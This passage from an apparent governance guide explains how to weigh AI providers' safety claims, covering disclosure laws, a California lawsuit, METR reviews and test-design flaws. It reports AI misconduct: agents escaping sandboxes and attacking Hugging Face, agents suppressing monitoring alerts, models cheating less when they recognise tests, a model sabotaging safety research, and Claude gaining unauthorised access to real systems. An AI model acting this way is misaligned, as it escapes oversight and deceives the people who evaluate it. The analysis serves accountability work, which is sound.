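The act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Much of a 300-page system card is about other subjects. If Orrin Labs were a frontier developer, the ban would cover its claim that Orrin Chat cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. It probably wouldn't cover the refusal rate, unless most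 of the harmful requests in the test were for that kind of help.

The law exempts a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so sincere belief in an obviously broken test is no defence. But a company that relied on a respectable test that later proved inadequate would probably be protected. That is fair to the company, though an honest error leaves the agency that bought the chatbot no better off than a dishonest one would.

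Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and explain each redaction, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. A reader can then usually see that something is missing, and an investigator can still ask for the original. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default, but the act does not require them to publish these summaries.

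The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a negligible share for the largest providers. Bad publicity and the attention of other regulators probably deter the largest providers more than the fine does.

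### How far deterrence can move a belief

In the earlier example, Orrin Labs had a 0.95 probability of publishing its reassuring statement about its weapons filter if the claim was true, and a 0.60 probability if it was false. The statement therefore raised the agency's belief in the claim from 0.70 to 0.79.

The figure of 0.60 combines two ways of being wrong. Suppose 0.30 is the chance that Orrin Labs knows the filter is poor and publishes the reassurance anyway, and the other 0.30 is the chance that it ran a weak test and believed the result. A ban on misleading statements with a good-faith exception mainly reduces the first chance.

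| Effect of the ban on knowing falsehoods | Probability of the statement if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | The agency's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Deters half of them | 0.45 | 2.11 | 0.83 |
| Deters all of them | 0.30 | 3.17 | 0.88 |

Even perfect deterrence leaves the agency below the 0.90 it needed for the full purchase, because deterrence doesn't make honest mistakes less likely. The even split between deliberate exaggeration and honest mistakes is invented, and a company with excellent testers would have a smaller chance of honest mistakes. Readers should adjust more for the law if they suspect deliberate exaggeration and expect the law to be enforced, but hardly adjust if they think the provider is honest but careless.

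### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but is not yet in force. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies, so New York will have a permanent body with a reason to read the documents.

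Illinois's law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires more checking. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Until the audits begin in 2028, a developer's statement under the Illinois law has much the same backing as one under California's. After that, some statements may rise to grade 3, depending on what the auditors get to see and what they examine. A governance document written now cannot rely on these audits, but it can require bidders to supply them once they exist.

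Under the European Union's AI Act, more of the information goes to officials and less to the public. The Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the large American providers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

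The Code's Model Documentation Form is a template covering a model's design, training, data and energy use. Each entry is marked for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for the companies that build products on the model. Those companies receive their entries without having to ask, while the AI Office and national authorities must request theirs. The public has no right to see any of the form, though the Code encourages providers to consider publishing some of it.

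The other document is the Model Report, which only the providers of the most capable models have to write. The provider sends it to the AI Office at about the time of release. In it, the provider has to justify the conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is more than many system cards contain. The public gets a summary at most, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks.

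The AI Office can give a provider's claims more weight than an outside reader can, because it sees the fuller argument and can evaluate the model itself, and because the Commission can fine a provider for supplying misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A town council that reads only the public summary gets some of the benefit, since the provider knows that an official may compare the summary with the fuller report. But the council can't tell whether anyone has made the comparison, and the AI Office's receipt of a report doesn't mean that it approves of the contents.

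### The disputes over OpenAI's frameworks

SB 53 requires companies to follow rules they wrote themselves, so disputes about compliance quickly become disputes about wording. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models against behaviour like deception, sabotage of safety research and hiding abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI answered that this reading of the framework was wrong, though it called the wording "ambiguous". Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the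 dispute, reports the company's argument that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work on its own over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

Whoever is right, anyone citing the framework in January as a promise of those safeguards would have relied on a commitment that OpenAI says it never made. When a commitment has two plausible readings, a governance document should rely on the weaker one until the company confirms the stronger one in writing.

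The later accusations concern a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet SB 53. According to Forlini, OpenAI says in the framework that it will assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September) contain no such tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it is "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish evaluations, remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices line up with regulation.

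The Midas Project's case looks stronger here than it did in February. A large developer must publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework, with their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it seems to have left the results out of the cards, and if it didn't, it seems not to have followed the framework. OpenAI might reply that its Preparedness evaluations are the required assessments under another name. That is plausible for cybersecurity, since the company rated Astra "critical" and published its reasons. It is less plausible for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not cover.

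Astra's card discusses human control of the model, and Capital notes that it describes a system for detecting misaligned behaviour in real time. But the card gives no tier, so an outsider cannot tell whether that system meets the framework's requirements for a model at Astra's level of risk. A procurement file can cite the card as evidence that OpenAI reports having such a system, but not as evidence that Astra complies with the framework.

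### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit followed OpenAI's announcement in July that agents running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

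California's case against OpenAI rests partly on what the company told the public. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta relies on OpenAI's repeated assurances that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring of its models and secure sandboxes for testing them. He also cites assurances that the experimental sessions took place under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public, because OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed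 to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for.

Bonta brought the case under two general California laws: the public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. He wants a court order, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and at that rate the penalty for misleading 400 people would match SB 53's $1 million.

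No court has ruled on these allegations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also says that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps.

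A complaint is also an interested party's document, and a reader can assess it claim by claim, like a system card. Bonta's statement that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is a judgment that he has to prove. His statement that OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing deserves more weight, because he attributes it to the company's own admission to his office, and a misquotation would be easy to expose. It doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK points out. Another admission by OpenAI supports the state's case on monitoring. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

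The case also shows that a legal power to demand more information may produce little at first. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. He alleges that the company replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. Until a court settles the dispute or the documents come out, the subpoena adds very little to what anyone else can conclude about OpenAI's statements.

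Politico found that the July break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require monitoring of those models for serious incidents. Currently, a provider's account of a released model has more specific legal backing than its account of how it tests models internally.

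General consumer law can apply to both. On 12 November, several nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In a separate suit under the state's trade practices law, Florida's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Courts have not yet tested those claims either.

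### Why a roadmap binds less than a statement of fact

Since the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. If an advertiser mentions a level of proof, such as "tests show", it must have at least that proof. The FTC applied this rule to AI in 2025, when it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53 per cent accurate on general text, which is close to chance.

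The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has brought similar cases. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025, the SEC charged Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, when people still handled most of the orders.

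All of these cases concerned claims about what a product did at the time of the statement, so someone could compare the claim with the product and find a mismatch. If Presto had announced that it aimed to remove human order-takers by 2028, the SEC would have had to show something about the company's state of mind, for example that it had no such plan or knew the target was impossible.

US securities law gives forecasts extra protection. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The protection covers only private lawsuits against companies that already report to the SEC, so it doesn't apply to initial public offerings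 or stop the SEC from bringing its own case. It also doesn't cover a statement of present fact made alongside a forecast. If a company says "We have a working prototype and expect to release it next year", only the expectation about the release is protected.

A company that misses a target on its roadmap has usually broken no law. The law does weakly support the inference that the company really had that aim when it published the roadmap. How often companies meet such targets is a separate, empirical question.

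A promise's legal force also depends on where it appears. If Orrin Labs were a large frontier developer and put "we will retest the filter every three months" in its SB 53 framework, it would have to comply. In a blog post, the same sentence would be a statement of intention, and a customer would need to show that it was deceptive when Orrin Labs made it. An agency that wants to rely on the retests should look for the promise in the framework or write it into the contract.

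### Whether liability makes providers say less

Critics of disclosure laws argue that they punish candour. A company that writes a detailed framework gives its opponents more to hold against it than one that writes "we take appropriate measures". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", which gives cautious lawyers a reason to choose few. OpenAI's experience could encourage that caution. The four risk categories and three tiers in its governance framework gave the Midas Project something precise to look for. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

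The objection is right about detail and voluntary disclosures, and Wan and colleagues gave fear of liability as one reason so few companies publish risk results at release. It is weaker for subjects the law requires developers to cover. A large developer in California can shorten its summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment but cannot lawfully omit it. Gaps are also more informative under such a law, because a missing required result is reason to suspect either a breach or an assessment that never took place.

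So far, the large providers have continued to disclose incidents. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack when no California rule required it to. In September, with investigations under way, it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports. According to the same report, however, AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A few months under scrutiny is also a poor guide to what companies will write once courts start imposing penalties.

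Duties like California's probably make providers' documents more reliable on the required subjects and somewhat vaguer on everything else. A governance writer can check for added vagueness by comparing a provider's successive documents. If a later framework replaces a number with an adjective, the new statement is less likely to be false only because it claims less, and it should carry less weight as evidence.

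The table sets out the change in weight for six kinds of statement, compared with the same words published under no legal duty.

| Statement | Duty behind it | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment in a system card | SB 53 requires it from large developers and bans materially misleading statements, with a good-faith exception. | Moderate rise if the worry is dishonesty, almost none if it is a poor test |
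| Promise in a safety framework | SB 53 obliges large developers to comply with their own frameworks. | Clear rise for a specific promise, little for a vague one |
| Model Report sent to the EU's AI Office | The Commission can fine the provider for misleading information and evaluate the model. | Large rise for the AI Office, small rise for readers of the public summary |
| Test score in advertising | US advertisers need a reasonable basis before they publish. | Small to moderate rise, and a good reason to ask for the basis |
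| Target or forecast in a roadmap | The company must not deceive people about its plans, but warnings protect it from many investor lawsuits. | Small rise for the claim that the company has the aim, none for the claim that it will succeed |
| Vague praise, such as "industry-leading safeguards" | Courts usually treat it as sales talk that nobody relies on. | None |

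## Checking whether a safety conclusion follows from the evidence given

A provider can report every test honestly and still draw a conclusion that the tests don't support. Bans on misleading statements do little about this, because the provider usually believes its conclusion. A reader doesn't have to be a scientist to find the flaw, since it is often in the reasoning from the tests to the conclusion.

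Suppose Orrin Labs writes this in its system card: "We gave Orrin 4 a set of 150 questions about laboratory work in biology, and it answered 58 per cent correctly. The risk of biological misuse is therefore low." The agency can test the argument by looking for six things.

| What to find | What Orrin Labs wrote | What the agency still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | The risk is low. | What "low" means, and whether it covers the model, the product or the whole company |
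| The threat | "Biological misuse" | Who would misuse the model, and which part of the work they couldn't do without it |
| The result that would have changed the conclusion | Nothing | The score at which Orrin Labs would have stopped calling the risk low, and whether it chose that score before the test |
| The version and safeguards tested | "Orrin 4" | Whether this was the released version, and whether the weapons filter was on |
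| How hard the testers tried | They "gave" it the questions. | How many attempts the model had, with which tools and instructions |
| What the company withheld | Nothing | Whether it left out questions, results or whole tests, and whether any outsider has seen them |

The missing result in the third row weakens the safety conclusion most, because Orrin Labs might have called the risk low whether the model scored 58, 78 or 98 per cent. The score is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since trained biologists might average 40 per cent on the same questions.

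### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a much fuller version of this list in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities in system cards and similar documents. Its 28 criteria cover six topics: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, the effort to bring out the model's abilities (elicitation), the model's performance, the comparison with people, and the interpretation of the results. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

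A lay reader might not think of some of the criteria. For instance, a company should state how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they had any notable disagreements about them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, any details that are too dangerous to publish, and print that body's statement in the report.

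The first version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. It leaves out red-teaming and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard concerns the quality of reporting, not of the tests.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. Two analysts rated most tests separately, all three authors then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. All three authors had helped to write STREAM. The companies published their reports before it existed, so low marks show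 gaps in reporting rather than a failure to keep a promise.

Of the 23 criteria overall, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, at least in part. The best in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

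None of the three reports contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete result that would have refuted the company's conclusion. So two of the six items in the agency's table were missing from some of the industry's best documents.

Two of Reed and colleagues' examples show how such omissions can change a reader's conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which gives an impression of steady progress. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, and Gemini turned out to beat the experts on three of the six tests and to be plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

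OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in which each question had one correct option. SecureBio, which developed the test, later published a recommended format in which the model must identify every correct option. In that format o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier scores that o3 was no more capable than o1. OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation that had not yet been published, but it could have warned readers that its format might hide a difference between the models.

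### An earlier critique, and what changed after it

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, was harsher about the same generation of reports, arguing in 2025 that they mostly failed to support the companies' claims that their models were not too dangerous. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, but OpenAI didn't explain why such scores put the model just below the threshold instead of above it. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold for stronger safeguards but mostly didn't explain what its pass marks meant or which tests had determined that decision.

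Stein-Perlman also collected examples of weak elicitation. On one group of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but it had scored 0.51 in earlier tests by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety arguments. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a similar test, then allowed the model several attempts at each task and reported about 0.72. Anthropic has said that its scores and METR's are not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman admits that he chose his examples selectively. Still, gaps this large suggest that some scores reflect the testers' effort as much as the model's ability. A company arguing that its model is safe benefits from a low score, so it has less reason to draw out the model's full ability than it would when advertising the model.

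The companies' arguments began to change in the same year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers (automatic filters) to block help with biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had dangerous abilities. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about ChatGPT Agent that July. By August 2026 Anthropic said that its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In these areas the companies have moved from arguing that their models lack dangerous abilities to arguing that the models may have them but safeguards will stop people from using them.

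That answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, since a company that assumes its model is dangerous doesn't need to explain away high scores. But the safety conclusion then depends on the safeguards, so the reader needs to know how often determined attackers get past the filter, whether every route to the model passes through it, and how soon the company would notice a failure. STREAM's first version offers little on these points.

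A company's conclusion about capability can also stay the same because the company changed the threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concludes that its models do not meet the new threshold. A governance document that repeats this conclusion should also quote the threshold.

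### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

METR's reviews are examples of a careful outsider checking a whole safety argument. On 8 May 2026 it published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the section of Anthropic's February report that deals with AI doing research and development by itself. The worry is that such AI could make progress in AI, or in a field such as weapons research, too fast for anyone to control.

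Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. Its argument had five steps:

1. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to measure its newest model.
2. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.
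3. After follow-up conversations, it reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
4. It concluded that the model was not close to fully automating AI research.
5. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and so considered the risk from automated research in general to be low.

METR found that the employee survey could not support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box, although a 45 per cent chance would be an alarming basis for calling a risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

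METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well, even when they answer sincerely. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent.

Five of the 16 employees had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and wrote that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have been that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50 per cent.

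A single answer hardly changes the result, but other things also pushed the survey towards a reassuring outcome. Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so an employee who had misread the question and answered too low was not prompted to correct the mistake. Staff read in the opening lines that the survey would help decide whether a stricter safety level applied, and in one table they were asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR classed the follow-ups and the wording as minor problems and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

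It was more critical of the last two steps. Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous work in biology. A model also doesn't need to automate research fully to be dangerous in this way. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the data while people only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. In a table of the report's main claims, it also agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but marked itself "uncertain" about whether this was enough to establish that the risk was very low. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the original report to go on. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any credible report,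 after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating an important field.

METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but not that Anthropic's report showed this. A governance document could accurately state that "METR agreed in May 2026 that this risk was very low, relying partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report". An outside check supports this statement (evidence grade 3), but only for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR noted that the finding did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

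The difference matters when a rule-maker wants to reuse an argument. If a procurement rule accepted a 16-person survey because its conclusion turned out to be right, the next provider could submit the same kind of survey for a much more capable model. The evidence that persuaded METR came from months of public use, which a new model would not have had.

A drafter also has to check which version of the review she is citing. METR published one version that reviewed the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections it had promised. The second contains no criticism of how Anthropic presented its evidence, because METR removed the point about the missing answer. Anyone who read only that version could easily think there had never been a problem.

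### The reviews of the August report

METR has since reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered alignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts but did neither. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The pattern is the same as in May, but the evidence is thinner because the reviewers had little beyond the report itself.

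METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models that existed on 15 July. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. Anthropic had written that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

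A drafter could therefore cite METR to support the statement that the risk was low in July, but not the statement that the threshold had not been crossed. The two statements appear close together in the report, so a summary could easily merge them.

Anyone who cites METR's estimate of the acceleration is trusting METR's judgment, because outsiders can't follow its reasoning from the data. METR based the estimate on about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's data, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may well be a good reason to withhold them, and METR was at least free to state whether its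 findings depended on redacted material.

### Bad results under reassuring summaries

A conclusion can also fail to follow from the evidence when a document's summary is more favorable than the results it summarizes. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, checked Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for this problem. It compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. The centre's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, a problem it also found at OpenAI and Google.

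The safety findings matter more here. The card includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to study its behaviour. The new model and its safeguards were also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and it handled self-harm less well. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but under a reassuring headline, which Simula's researchers call the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows. They found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

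Readers can't judge "seven times as likely" without knowing the starting rate. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent and a rise from 5 to 35 per cent are both sevenfold, but they would justify very different decisions. Either rise would still contradict a claim in the summary that the new model is as safe as the old one. Readers can look for such contradictions without technical knowledge by listing every measure that got worse since the last version and checking whether the summary includes it.

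Simula also criticises a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. This could protect the public, but it complicates outside testing. If a researcher finds that the public product can't do a task, the safeguard may be the reason, and the underlying model may be more capable than her result suggests.

### Models that recognise tests

A test shows how a model behaves during the test. Some models can tell when a situation is artificial, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently when they do.

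In its August report, Anthropic describes training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores even by cheating, then giving it coding tasks on which cheating was possible. The trained model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, according to the result quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It often reasoned that the test required it not to cheat. Before this training, the model cheated about as much with those instructions as without them. The experiment shows that training can produce a model that behaves better under observation, but not that any released model does so.

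Suppose Orrin Labs runs 100 scenarios to check whether its model ever sabotages a user's work. A good model never does, but a bad one does so in 5 per cent of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests.

| Scenarios that the bad model recognises | Probability that it passes all 100 | Likelihood ratio of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95^100 = 0.006 | 169 |
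| 90 | 0.95^10 = 0.60 | 1.7 |
| All 100 | 1 | 1 |

A clean record is overwhelming evidence that the model is good if a bad model would recognise none of the scenarios as tests. If a bad model would recognise 90 of them, the same record is about as strong as the company's bare reassurance in the earlier example. Running more scenarios of the same kind strengthens the evidence only slowly, because the bad model would recognise most of those too.

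Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz replies that the problem would be much worse if a model were dangerously misaligned. The calculation supports him, because it depends on how often a dangerously misaligned model would recognise the test, and the recognition rate of apparently well-behaved models may be a poor guide to that.

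Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic, checking whether results change when the model shows signs of suspicion, or looking at ordinary use. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR warned that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. Ordinary use is good evidence against frequent and visible misbehaviour, but it is weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden misbehaviour and provides no evidence about a model that hasn't been released.

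Evaluation awareness weakens a test most when the test is meant to show what a model is inclined to do, or that it lacks an ability, since the model could underperform on purpose.

### Safeguards that were not running as described

A safety argument that relies on a safeguard holds only if the safeguard works and is switched on everywhere that matters. Providers mostly publish evidence that it works, and less about where it is switched on.

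In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced those safeguards, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic never reached review. The absence of alarms from the platforms during those eleven months was therefore not evidence of safety, because there would have been no alarms whether or not anyone had misused the models.

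Anthropic then had a Claude model search every message people had sent on the platforms during that time. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and another 30 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

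The February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It assumed, without saying so, that all the traffic passed through the classifiers, so a reader would not have caught the error by using the full STREAM checklist or studying the classifiers' test scores. If Orrin Labs' filter blocks 99 per cent of the dangerous requests it checks but runs on only 98 per cent of the traffic, about 3 per cent of dangerous requests get through, three times the share implied by the test score. That share could be much higher if people with bad intentions learn where the gap is and send their requests through it.

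A search after the fact is also a test, and it can miss things. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), another of Anthropic's disclosures, gives an example. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, including some from a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

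Like Anthropic, OpenAI has this kind of problem. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring were weaker than the company had told the public. METR's *Updates* records that in October 2026 two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several.

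Before relying on Orrin Labs' filter, the agency should ask which users and which routes to the model bypass it. It should also ask how the company would find out if the filter stopped running, and when the company last checked.

### Whether to hold admissions against a provider

Without the August report there would be no public account of the classifier gap, and Anthropic says it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. Defenders of the reports conclude that critics should be careful, because companies will stop admitting failures if every admission becomes a reason to buy from someone else.

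Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, accepts much of this. He had been sceptical of periodic risk reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He also came away somewhat less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected stronger arguments. Both reactions are reasonable, since the company's openness is a separate matter from the risk its models pose.

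The defence is strongest when an agency compares providers. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If an agency marked Anthropic down for the gap and gave the others full marks, it would be rewarding them for not publishing similar information, without knowing why they hadn't.

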